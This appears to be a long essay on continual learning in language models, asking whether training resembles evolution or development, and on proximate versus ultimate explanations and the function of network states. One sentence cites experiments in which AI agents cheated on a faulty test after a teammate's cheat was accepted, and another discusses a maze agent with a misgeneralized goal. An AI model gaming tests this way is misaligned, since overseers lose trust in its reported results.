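New training can overwrite what a network learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues measured it in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (2026) using invented facts, for example that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained a model with 4 billion weights on 20 facts, one after another, and then asked it about the first 19.

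| How the model learned each fact | Correct on the first 19 facts |
|---|---|
| One statement, repeated in two formats | 1% |
| Distillation, with answers written by the teacher | 13% |
| Distillation, with answers written by the student | 27–31% |
| 24 varied examples | 46% |

The varied examples included paraphrases, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. For comparison, the original model answered 91% of questions correctly when the fact was in its prompt, though under more lenient marking.

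How well the model remembered a fact depended on how it learned later facts. In a second experiment, O'Neill and colleagues taught it one fact and then ten others. When the later facts came as repeated statements, accuracy on the first was 8–9%, however the model had learned it, compared with 44–48% when the later facts came as varied examples. Even in 54 cases where the model failed every question about a fact, it typically retained 69% of the increase in log-probability that training had given to a statement of that fact.

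Training can damage unrelated knowledge as well. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) taught a model 1,000 trivia facts. Finetuning all the weights with small steps changed almost nothing. At the step size that taught the model most, its score on the new facts rose from 0.36 to 0.65, but its score on a different set of questions fell from 0.14 to 0.01 and its loss on school maths problems rose from 1.5 to 3.5. Changing only a few slots in a memory layer brought the score on the new facts above 0.7 and kept the maths loss below 1.5. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added such layers to already trained models and again found much less forgetting than with full finetuning.

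### Notes instead of weights

A system can learn without changing its weights by storing what it learns as text and putting that text into later contexts. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes agents with fixed weights that learn from feedback after deployment. Anyone can read, correct or delete the stored text, and once it is deleted the model behaves as it did before.

Systems that store text can still forget. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on one model with 8 billion weights, which had to learn to use software tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions. One method, GEPA, repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. It improved performance on the financial questions by almost 40%, but lost nearly all of this gain after rewriting the instructions for biology. Another method, ACE,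 which edits a file of advice a little at a time, was only slightly more stable. The only method that finished at or above its starting score on all three tasks changed the weights. At each stage, it used the previous version of the model as a teacher, so that new training would not pull the model too far from what it had learned. The comparison used only one order of three tasks, so it doesn't establish that changing weights is generally better.

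### Continual learning in late 2026

Continual learning is learning that goes on after deployment and persists from one use to the next. Most language models still didn't learn this way by changing their weights in November 2026, when *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) described the usual model as "trained once and frozen".

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main obstacle is certification, not computing power. After a developer releases a model, people test its safety, measure its performance and build software around it. This work applies to one particular set of weights, and changing them puts it in doubt. The paper proposes a way for a model to keep learning without changing the released file.

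*CLaaS* (2026) takes the opposite approach. Its system collects an agent's interactions during deployment, trains on them, and loads the new weights into the running server. Such a system has to determine what to learn from each interaction, a problem that *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) addresses. For example, a lawyer who tells a model to be brief may mean only in emails, not in contracts. The model may be able to work this out while the remark is still in context. An update to the weights has to include the same limit, or the model will start writing short contracts too.

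Fan and colleagues let a model with 27 billion weights change those weights by writing code, without gradient descent. The model could run copies of itself to test its edits. In eight sessions, it could also check an edit on reserved problems before submitting it. It submitted an edit in three of those sessions and withdrew its edit in the other five. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. That edit increased one setting by the same amount in every linear-attention layer, and fewer answers then hit the length limit. On one problem, the original model had repeated one sentence 549 times without answering. Three smaller models from the same family either made no edit or made edits that broke them.

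Accuracy rose with each submitted edit, but each edit replaced the previous one instead of building on it, and every session started from the original weights.

### Which systems break Mayr's rule

Mayr's third claim was that nothing an individual acquires during its life changes the code it passes on. If a language model's weights correspond to the code and each use of the model to a life, the equivalent claim fails when something acquired in one use changes the weights that later uses start from.

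| System | What changes | Does anything acquired in use enter the starting weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Activations | No |
| Test-time training layers and Titans | Activations and a temporary memory | No |
| Stored notes | Text outside the network | No |
| Context distillation | Weights | Only if the context came from use |
| SEAL with successive edits | Weights | Yes |
| CLaaS | Weights | Yes |
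| Self-editing by Fan and colleagues | Weights | Yes for later users, no for later editing sessions |

Test-time training layers and Titans only shorten the timescale of gradient descent, which used to happen only during training. They carry it out within a single text, and each new text starts from the same initial weights, W_0. Stored notes carry information from one use to the next, but outside the weights. This is more like a young bird learning its migration route from its elders than Lamarckian inheritance.

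SEAL's successive edits and CLaaS do break the rule. With a system like CLaaS, a reply today could depend on a stranger's conversation last week that is in neither the original training text nor the current context, so explaining the reply might require a record of every update since release. One bad update can also make a model worse for everyone who uses it afterwards. Mayr's animals don't face this risk, because what a goose learns can't damage the genes its goslings inherit.

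How well the comparison with inheritance fits depends on who gets the new weights. If one person keeps a private copy that learns from their conversations, the copy is more like a single animal gaining experience over a long life, which is consistent with Mayr's rule. The comparison fits better when a company loads the updated weights for all its users, because the changes then reach people who had no part in the conversations that produced them.

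## Tinbergen's four questions asked of a transformer

When a company loads updated weights for all its users, it changes a model and spreads the change to every copy at once. The change looks like development, while its spread looks like evolution. The same ambiguity appears in *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019). The paper lists upgrades that designers send to a machine as part of how its behaviour develops. But when a software update brings a useful change to millions of self-driving cars, the paper calls the change a "mutation" and discusses it under evolution.

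"Machine behaviour", a paper published in *Nature*, proposed studying machines as biologists study animals, and adapted Tinbergen's four questions to them. Mechanism concerns what triggers and produces a behaviour. Development concerns how an individual machine acquired it, whether from design choices, training data that people selected, or its own experience. A trading program, for instance, may pick up odd short-term strategies from its past trades and the market's response. Learning from a prompt fits best under the machine's own experience.

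Function concerns what a behaviour does for the people who build or use the machine. This affects which behaviours spread, since other firms copy a profitable trading strategy when they hire its developers or work out how it operates. Evolution concerns the ancestry of the design. Engineers reuse old parts, so a machine may respond to some feature of its input only because that feature mattered in an early application. Rahwan and colleagues note that most animals inherit from two parents in a single event, while an algorithm can take parts from anywhere and has a designer with a goal.

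In this scheme, training belongs to development. Many researchers have since described training in developmental terms. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) treats it as ontogeny, Tinbergen's word for development. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) plots how training data affect the parts of a small model and describes the changing plot as a growing body with a back, a belly and a fin. Models that started from different random weights developed in much the same way.

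### Is training development or evolution?

Others think training is more like evolution. Jacob Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, starts with how training differs from human learning. A language model reads several orders of magnitude more text than any person. Finetuning it on a new skill takes a large dataset and can wreck an old skill, while a person may need only an explanation or a few examples. Buckman argues that these differences disappear if we compare gradient descent to evolution and in-context learning to what a person learns in a lifetime. Ku and colleagues draw a similar parallel, but only between the problems the two kinds of system solve.

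In *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, the linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro (2026) make the fullest case for seeing training as a form of evolution. They are replying to the claim that language models, which learn grammar from text alone, show that children could also learn it without an innate grammar. They argue that if training is a form of evolution, a model's success is no evidence of how children acquire language.

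Chemla and Nefdt (2024), in *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, also deny that language models refute innate grammar, but they compare training to a child's acquisition of language rather than to evolution. They compare natural selection to the way laboratories choose among models. Laboratories have kept the designs that handle language well, so a model's success doesn't show what a learner without any bias towards language could do. Both comparisons for training lead to the same conclusion about children, so that conclusion gives us no reason to prefer either.

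Grimmer counts every change to the weights within a training run as development. In his framework, evolution begins only when someone restarts the network with different starting weights or a different learning rule, chosen based on how earlier runs went.

The amount of data can't settle the matter either. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro report that a person would have to read for about 2,855 years without a break to read GPT-3's training text, which they take as a sign that training works on an evolutionary scale. They got the figure from ChatGPT, and it is about right for someone who reads 200 words a minute, if every token counts as a word. Grimmer similarly calculates that an unbroken line of human ancestors hearing 20,000 words a day for 100,000 years would have heard 730 billion words, compared with the 300 billion tokens GPT-3 trained on. But he concludes that engineers have used an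 evolutionary amount of data for development.

### Four tests

A better approach is to check whether training has the defining features of natural selection. The table also includes laboratories' choice among models, which Chemla and Nefdt regard as the real counterpart of evolution.

| Feature | Natural selection | One training run | Laboratories choosing among models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Many individuals | One set of weights | Many models |
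| Selection | Mutations arise whether or not they help, and some spread | A program calculates a helpful change and makes it | People design variants, test them and drop most |
| Inheritance | Genes, but not what individuals learned | Every change to the weights so far | Designs, methods, data and sometimes weights |
| Reset | Each individual develops afresh | The activations start afresh with each text, but the weights don't | New models often start from random weights |

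Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro define evolution as blind variation and selection in populations over generations. They say that for a language model, the population is the space of all possible settings of the weights. But almost none of those networks ever exists, and a setting that nobody has tried can't die out or leave descendants. The population that Chemla and Nefdt have in mind does exist, though their estimate that people have tested millions of language models is imprecise.

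Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro also call each step of gradient descent a small mutation. *Computational Modelling of Plasticity-Led Evolution* (2022) points out that Darwinian evolution requires that there be no direct causal link from selection to mutation. Cold winters make mutations for thick fur spread once they have arisen, but don't make them more likely to arise. In gradient descent, by contrast, the program uses the error to determine each change, rather than trying out variants and discarding the bad ones.

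Buckman's better argument is that, under certain assumptions, such as those in Grimmer's derivation, the expected change in a trait follows the gradient of fitness. This supports the limited parallel that Ku and colleagues draw, since both processes follow a gradient. But it doesn't show that they are the same process, because different processes can reach the same result.

Laboratories try out variants and discard most of them. But engineers design each variant in the hope that it will help, whereas animal evolution is blind, as Chemla and Nefdt acknowledge. Engineers choosing which variants to keep are more like Waddington choosing which flies would breed, although he didn't design the flies.

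If gradient descent is evolution, its form of inheritance is closer to Lamarck's version than to Darwin's. Suppose that each training text is a short life. The network processes the text, its activations disappear, and its errors on that text directly determine a small change to the weights before the next one. Something from one life therefore enters the code with which the next begins, which Mayr thought impossible in animals.

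Evolution and training also differ in how much information they pass on. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* reports that Patel objected to comparing the two because evolution has to fit everything into about 3 gigabytes of DNA, so what it finds is closer to a way of learning than to a store of knowledge. At two bytes per weight, GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, and its weights hold many facts as well as ways of using a prompt. Buckman similarly concedes that language models have more parameters than human DNA can match, and that a model at the start of a conversation is far more capable than a newborn baby.

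The result of the reset test depends on what counts as a life. For Grimmer, a life is a whole training run, and a reset returns the network to some starting weights, which doesn't happen in ordinary training. The comparison with evolution works well if a life is a single context, as Buckman has it, because each conversation starts from the same weights, as each animal starts from a genotype. The weights of a network in use can therefore serve as a genotype even if gradient descent is nothing like natural selection.

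For a single network, then, training fits better under development. There is one individual, changes accumulate in it, and no rivals die.

In Patel's 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, places training between human evolution and human learning, and in-context learning between long-term and short-term human learning. He reasons that a language model starts from random weights, whereas a baby's brain starts with structure that evolved. Training therefore has to do some of what evolution did for us as well as what learning does, which would explain why it needs so much text. But placing training between the two doesn't tell us which features it shares with each, and what we can infer from the comparison depends on those features.

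### Four answers about the Burringo

If we classify training as development, we can ask all four questions of GPT-3's sentence about the Burringo. Development has two entries in the table because GPT-3 acquired the ability to use new words in training but learned what this one meant from the prompt. The last two columns show how changing the context or the training data would affect each answer.

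| Question | Answer | Different context | Different training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Attention heads bring information from the definition and the earlier entries to the position where GPT-3 is writing | Changes | Can change |
| Development in training | Text that repeats templates with new contents favoured weights that use one instance to predict the next | Stays the same | Changes |
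| Development in the context | Three entries showed the format, and a definition supplied the meaning | Changes | The entries stay the same, but their effect can change |
| Function | In training, better predictions; in use, letting people set a task without retraining the model | Stays the same | Stays the same, though the model may perform it worse |
| Evolution | OpenAI enlarged a design that had worked in GPT-2, which descends from the transformer of 2017 | Stays the same | Stays the same for GPT-3, but poor results could affect its successors |

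If the prompt had defined a Burringo as a kind of soup, GPT-3 would probably have written about eating one. The same attention heads could do the same jobs with different content, so the mechanism would change only in its details. Removing the three earlier entries would change the mechanism more, because GPT-3 would have no example of a sentence that follows a definition and would have to rely more on what its weights store about dictionaries. The account of its training would stay the same in both cases.

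Changing the training data can make a model worse at using the same prompt. When Chen and colleagues corrupted the parallel phrases in the training text of several GPT-2 models, the models became much worse at using examples. If the same had happened to GPT-3, having "whatpu", "farduddle" and "yalubalu" in its prompt would have helped it less. To fully explain how the context shaped the sentence, we therefore need some account of training, but we can explain how GPT-3 came to use new words without mentioning any particular prompt.

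Of Tinbergen's four questions, only the one about mechanism has an answer that both training and context can change directly. What the attention heads did on this occasion depends on weights formed over months of training and a context a person wrote in a minute. A description of what they did doesn't by itself show which features came from the weights and which from the context.

The answer about function needs the most interpretation. Biologists have to work out what an animal's trait is for. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that function is easier to identify in AI, because people state what a system is optimised to do. For GPT-3, that was predicting the next token. But *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) points out that a thing's function can change when people select it for a new purpose, as when a wallpaper cleaner became a toy. Developers now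 train most chatbots further to answer questions and give advice, so predicting text is no longer their only function. GPT-3 hadn't had this training in 2020. Its ability to use a new word had helped it predict text, and that ability became useful for another reason once people discovered what they could do with prompts.

That reason also connects function to evolution. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adapts the four questions to research on how networks work internally. Its question about evolution is what incentives shaped the dominant models. Developers who saw that prompting was useful had an incentive to build more models like GPT-3. This incentive explains why later models have the ability, but not how it formed in any one model's weights.

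### Just-so stories about finished networks

Most research on mechanisms examines a network only after training. Naomi Saphra (2023), in *Interpretability Creationism*, argues that this can lead researchers to tell just-so stories, in which they find a striking pattern and infer that the network needs it. But the pattern may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, because the network used it early in training and later found another method. It may also be a side effect of training that was never useful.

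Saphra gave an example in *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), an interview with *Quanta Magazine*. Networks that classify images often contain neurons that respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. When researchers prevented such neurons from forming during training, performance improved, even though the neurons seem necessary for recognising cats. Saphra describes her work in nearly Mayr's terms, saying that most researchers ask how a model works while she asks why it works that way.

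She compares training to evolution but adds that gradient descent isn't literally biological evolution, and elsewhere she calls studies of training "developmental". Her argument depends only on a network having a history that its final state may not reveal, so it holds whether training is classed as evolution or as development.

Saphra accepts that some claims about mechanism need no history. A researcher can establish from the finished network alone that a neuron responds to French, or that the activations contain some piece of information. The researcher risks telling a just-so story when they go on to say why the neuron is there or what it is for. Saphra proposes repeating the same analysis on several copies of the network saved during training, which usually takes little extra work.

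Watching training isn't enough to establish causes either. "Causal claims require interventions!" Saphra writes, giving the example of antibiotic resistance, which biologists study by deliberately exposing bacteria to antibiotics. Researchers can intervene on a finished network by disabling a part, but Saphra explains in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* how the result can mislead. A part that no longer does its original job may have become entangled with others, so that removing it still causes damage. The network does depend on such a part, but not for the reason the part's behaviour suggests. A part can also seem unimportant in the finished network even though the network needed it to reach its final solution. The spare induction heads that Singh and colleagues studied are a mild case, since they mainly sped up learning.

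The tawny-flanked prinia, the African bird in Saphra's title, is an example of how other evidence can help. The markings on its eggs differ from one female to the next and help a prinia tell its own eggs from those of the cuckoo finch, which lays in its nest. European scientists mistook the markings for camouflage. Biologists have evidence of their real function that they couldn't have obtained by studying a single egg. They have compared species that the parasites target with species that the parasites don't, and have observed that nesting birds gradually lose their elaborate egg markings after reaching islands without parasites.

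Saphra and her colleagues, led by Angelica Chen, applied the same approach to BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. Some of its attention heads link a verb to its subject or object. In 2019, one group described these heads, and another found that removing them did more damage than removing others. These findings suggested that BERT uses the heads for grammar. But across 25 BERT models trained from different random starts, those with more of this structure were no better at grammar or at predicting words. Saphra suggests that the models may have differed too little for an effect to show.

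The team then followed the structure through training. It appeared abruptly at about 20,000 steps, as the loss dropped sharply, and scores on grammar tests jumped soon afterwards. To find out whether the structure caused the jump, they altered the training. Encouraging the structure made both it and the improvement in grammar appear earlier, while suppressing it left the model persistently poor at grammar. These results are much stronger evidence of causation than the timing alone. Neither change improved the model's predictions in the long run, but briefly suppressing the structure at the very start of training did.

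## Whether the distinction survives

One group of researchers removed BERT's grammar heads from the finished model, and another changed how the heads formed. These were separate investigations because training was over before anyone used the model. A network that learns from its context is still learning while it is being used. Biologists and philosophers rarely had networks in mind when they argued about Mayr's distinction, but their arguments suggest three positions on what happens to it in such a network.

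### Three positions

The most radical position is that the distinction fails once a system adapts as it operates. Thierry (2005), in *Integrating proximate and ultimate causation*, questioned the distinction in biology, partly because evolution includes processes on different timescales and partly because development constrains what selection can do. In-context learning supports this position better than any animal does. In the three-layer regression network, for instance, the network learns from its examples in the same steps that produce its prediction.

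In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call an explanation of a network faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. By that standard, a faithful explanation of the regression network has to include the in-context learning.

On a milder view, the distinction holds only relative to a chosen process. In the test-time training layer of Sun and colleagues, the first token moved the small model's weight from 0 to 0.4, and the layer's output at the second token was 5.04. The weight change is part of the history if we are explaining why the second output was 5.04, but it is a step in the mechanism if we are explaining how the layer processes a text of two tokens. Williams and colleagues argue that mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms and that no one level counts as the real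 one. They are discussing parts within parts, but the point also applies to steps within longer processes.

The distinction is still not arbitrary, because once someone has chosen an output to explain, what came before that output is a matter of fact. But engineers decide how long a context lasts and when to release new weights, whereas a goose's life has an obvious beginning and end.

According to the third position, the distinction is between two questions, how a network works and how it came to be, so it holds at any timescale. One sign that the questions differ is that the answer to one can change while the answer to the other stays the same, even within a forward pass. In the regression task, different examples can give the same sum, and layers that receive only the sum then do the same thing with it.

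Scholl and Pigliucci (2014) defend a version of this position in biology. They argue that the distinction is better understood as a way of simplifying a complete causal model, and that critics are wrong to think it ignores causal interactions. A biologist can leave development out of an explanation without claiming that development has no effect.

In his review *Proximate and ultimate causes* (2013), David Haig recommends dropping the term "ultimate cause" because it has come to cover two contrasts, one between immediate and historical causes and the other between a trait's mechanism and its adaptive function. The two contrasts need separate tests in networks too, since a network's present state may make its history unnecessary for one purpose but not for the other.

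### What the present state screens off

For an ordinary language model with weights w, context c and training history H,

p(output | w, c, H) = p(output | w, c)

Given the weights and the context, the training history has no further effect on the output. We know this from the design of the program that runs the network, rather than from experiments. The program uses only the weights, the context and perhaps some random numbers, so the past can affect the output only through them. Someone who knew GPT-3's weights and the prompt exactly could calculate the probability of each possible sentence about the Burringo without knowing what OpenAI had trained it on.

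Laland and colleagues describe the same independence in the caption to their diagram of Mayr's view. Given an animal's present genes and environment, its trait is independent of everything else in the diagram. A proximate explanation therefore only has to cover how the genes and environment interact, and an ultimate explanation covers where they came from. The equation for networks extends this to a case Laland and colleagues didn't discuss.

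It also extends to learning within a context. To save time, programs that run language models usually store the keys and values of earlier tokens instead of computing them again. If K stands for these stored numbers and x for the current token, then

p(next token | w, K, x, earlier text) = p(next token | w, K, x)

An operator could delete the words "whatpu", "farduddle" and "yalubalu" after the model had processed them, and the probabilities for the next token would be the same. The words would still have caused the result, but only through the numbers the model had computed from them and stored.

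If the weights change in use, the independence holds moment by moment. With w_t for the weights at time t and c_t for the context,

p(output at t | w_t, c_t, everything earlier) = p(output at t | w_t, c_t)

Last week's conversation with a stranger can affect today's reply only through today's weights. The weights the company released are no longer enough to predict that reply, and predicting next week's replies would also require the data the model will train on before then. If the update rule carries over part of the previous change, as in Titans, the present state must also include that change.

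Laland and colleagues' diagram has a similar structure. An embryo's developing traits change its environment and which of its genes are active, and both affect its later development. A biologist explaining that development would therefore need to know the embryo's state at each stage, not just its genes and environment at the start.

The equations hold for any machine that keeps its whole memory in its present state, including a thermostat, so they can't show which of the three positions is right. They do show that someone who knows a network's whole state can predict its behavior without knowing its history, even if the network learns in context or its weights change.

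### When people know only part of the state

In practice, people often know only how a network behaves, and its history can still carry information that its behaviour doesn't. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) describes 20 experiments on pairs of networks that had different histories and then the same final training. Most pairs came to behave alike, but their internal representations still differed, even after 50,000 further shared updates in a stress test. *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) reports something similar in small recurrent networks that first learned one of two tasks and then all learned a third. The features of the weights that affected the loss converged, but other features kept different values that reflected the first task.

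Such hidden differences can matter once learning resumes. For example, a network might multiply its input by a and then by b, so that only the product ab affects its output. A network with a = 1 and b = 1 then gives the same output for every input as one with a = 2 and b = 0.5. If both are trained towards a product of 2, with the loss ½(2 − ab)² and a step size of 0.1, then after one step the first network's product is 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 and the second's is 2.05 × 0.7 = 1.435.

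In *When does a network's training history predict its future learning*, Hofmann and Mäder (2026) made this kind of change to small networks to check their measure of future learning. They trained a copy of each network for 100 updates on a new task and recorded how much its loss fell. The measure detected the change even though the networks' outputs stayed the same.

Hofmann and Mäder then tested whether a record of training would improve predictions of this measure. One model used 748 measurements of the current network, and another also used a compact summary of its history. Adding the history increased the error by 21.4%, although with only six test histories the 90% interval ran from a 91.9% increase to an 8.1% decrease. They conclude that in these settings "the past acted through the state it left behind". This had to be true of the complete state, but they tested whether a practical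 set of measurements captures enough of it, and six histories are too few to rule out a small benefit from the record.

History did help Hofmann and Mäder forecast a more distant target, the final error, in 1,560 other training runs. After 12 of up to 240 passes through the data, a model that used the history did 30.3% better than taking the current error as the forecast. After 48 passes, they could no longer tell the two apart. This is consistent with the equations, because a single error figure is a tiny part of a network's state, and the history adds information such as how fast the error has been falling.

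History can also help people work out a mechanism. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, researchers can read every weight in a network and still not know how it performs a task. Elber-Dorozko, in *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*, imagines a scientist who has never seen a lightbulb, notices that it gives off heat and models it as a radiator. The model would not explain why the bulb passes electricity through thin wires in a glass tube, a design meant for making light. Elber-Dorozko adds that systems with different histories can still work in the same way, so history is only evidence about the mechanism.

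### Two agents with the same weights

The lightbulb also raises the question of what a thing is for, the other half of Haig's distinction. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but most people would say that only pumping is its function. On the etiological theory of function, which the philosopher Ruth Millikan helped to develop, this is because hearts were selected for pumping. A complete description of a heart today would include both effects, but not which one hearts were selected for.

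Two training runs can reward different things and still produce the same network. Suppose the maze agent described by Hubinger and colleagues is trained twice, with the same starting weights, mazes and random numbers. One run rewards the agent for reaching a door, and the other for reaching something red. If every door is red and nothing else is, the rewards are identical at every step, so the final weights are identical too.

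If both agents enter a maze with a blue door and a red chair, they have the same chance of going to the chair, because the equation for screening off applies. Going to the chair would be a mistake for the agent trained on doors but a success for the agent trained on red things. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes the philosopher Nicholas Shea's criterion for success, which gives this result. An outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the behaviour in the past. Those outcomes were reaching doors for the first agent and reaching red things for the second. None of these philosophers uses this pair of agents, but the example follows from their theory.

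One could object that the histories differ only in the reward program, because each network received exactly the same numbers. The etiological reply is that redness made no difference to the rewards in the first run, even though it was always present. It is debatable whether that is enough to give two identical networks different functions. The theory looks even stranger when applied to Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact duplicate of a person created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Swampman has no evolutionary history, so on the classical theory nothing in its head would be about anything.

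Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply Shea's reply to language models. Shea accepts that Swampman's internal states wouldn't represent anything definite at first, but thinks they could come to do so as it learned from feedback. On this view, functions can come from learning as well as from natural selection. A language model's training could therefore supply them, even if gradient descent is nothing like evolution.

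If a random number generator happened to produce the weights of Wang and colleagues' slot-machine agent, those weights would have no training history, but the agent could still learn from rewards within a context. If this in-context learning counts as learning from feedback, some of the agent's states could gain a function during 100 plays and lose it when the context ended. Shea didn't propose this, and someone who thinks learning has to leave a lasting change would reject it.

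A state that forms within a context might also get its function from a much older history. Millikan (1995), in *A Bet With Peacocke*, says that something new and unique to one individual can have a function defined by evolutionary history. A gosling's image of the farmer's boots is new, but the mechanism that formed it evolved by natural selection to find a parent to follow. By analogy, the activations that carried the meaning of "Burringo" had probably never occurred before, but training had shaped the heads that formed and used them. The activations could have a function that depends on training, even though they lasted only as long as the context.

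Philosophers are still debating whether a network's history determines what its states represent. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) asks whether activation patterns represent things like grapefruits and governments, or only words and grammar. It counts Mollo and Millière (2023) among those who appeal to etiological functions, which depend on a thing's history. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory applies a theory like Millikan's to the lists of numbers that some networks use for words, and concludes that these lists describe the contexts in which the words appear.

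*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* argues for an alternative. One possibility is that a model's function depends on how people use it now. The two maze agents would then have the same function as long as people used them for the same purpose. Their training would be irrelevant to their function, but their weights still wouldn't determine it, because the users' purpose isn't in the weights.

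### Triggering and structuring causes

The philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished two kinds of cause behind a single response. A triggering cause sets a process off, and a structuring cause explains why that trigger has that effect. For example, moving a computer mouse triggers the movement of the cursor. The hardware and programming are structuring causes, since they explain why moving the mouse moves the cursor instead of, say, ringing a bell. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, Dretske used this distinction to argue that what an animal's internal states represent can help explain its behaviour, even though biological events trigger that behaviour.

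Dretske's example wasn't about prompts, but the division suits one in which early examples set up the response to a later query.

| Earlier examples | Query | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo | Peru | Lima |
| France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo | Kenya | Nairobi |
| France: French, Japan: Japanese | Peru | Spanish |

The query triggers the answer. Changing it from "Peru" to "Kenya" gives a different answer by the same rule. The examples are structuring causes, because changing them changes what the model does with "Peru". Similarly, in Vaid's experiments, the faulty test triggered the cheating, and a teammate's accepted cheat helps explain why the test had that effect.

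The examples in "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo" also trigger whatever changes in the model's activations make it answer with capitals, and training is the structuring cause of that response. So the same examples are a trigger when we explain how the weights respond to them, and a structuring cause when we explain how the model answers the query. This supports the view that the distinction depends on which process we are explaining.

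The comparison with the mouse is slightly misleading, because the programming was in place before anyone moved the mouse. If a program stores the keys and values for the examples, the model has also processed the examples before the query arrives. If the program computes everything again, the examples and the query go through each layer together, and the model gives essentially the same answer. The examples are therefore structuring causes because of how the answer depends on them, not because the model processed them earlier.

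### One causal model

A single model can include both kinds of cause. *Using causal models to integrate proximate and ultimate causation* (Otsuka, 2015) uses causal graphs to translate a "proximate" causal structure into an "ultimate" evolutionary response. Its cases include epigenetic inheritance (in which offspring inherit changes in how genes are used), maternal effects and niche construction.

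Suppose that the birds that breed sing for 10 seconds longer than average. If genes pass on 30% of this difference, their offspring will sing for 3 seconds longer than average. If the offspring also copy their parents' songs, and copying passes on another 20%, they will sing for 5 seconds longer than average, assuming the two effects simply add. Copying is a proximate cause of each young bird's song, but a biologist who left it out would underestimate the evolutionary change.

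Otsuka's paper is about organisms, but one can draw a similar graph for a language model. Arrows run from the training data to the weights, and from the weights and the context to the activations and then the output. The weights screen off the training data from the output, since every path from the data to the output passes through them. In-context learning adds a chain of steps among the activations. Continual learning adds arrows from conversations to later weights.

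Explaining how the model works means taking the weights and context as given and following the arrows forward, while explaining how it came to work that way means following them back from the weights. These remain two questions, as the examples with the same sum show. The extra steps and arrows do make both explanations longer, and the radical position is right that an event can appear in both.

This is a weaker distinction than Mayr's. He also told biologists to look for proximate causes in the individual's body and surroundings, and for ultimate causes in thousands of generations of selection. To explain how a network that learns in use came to behave as it does, someone may have to look at its training, last week's updates or the previous line of the prompt.

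The graph can also include what the weights leave out. The graph for one maze agent has an arrow to the reward from reaching a door, and the graph for the other has an arrow to the reward from reaching something red. Someone who only wants to predict where the agents will go can ignore these arrows, because they come before the weights. But a developer who wants to know whether going to the red chair was a mistake can't tell from the weights, and would have to look at the reward program or ask what people are using the agent for.
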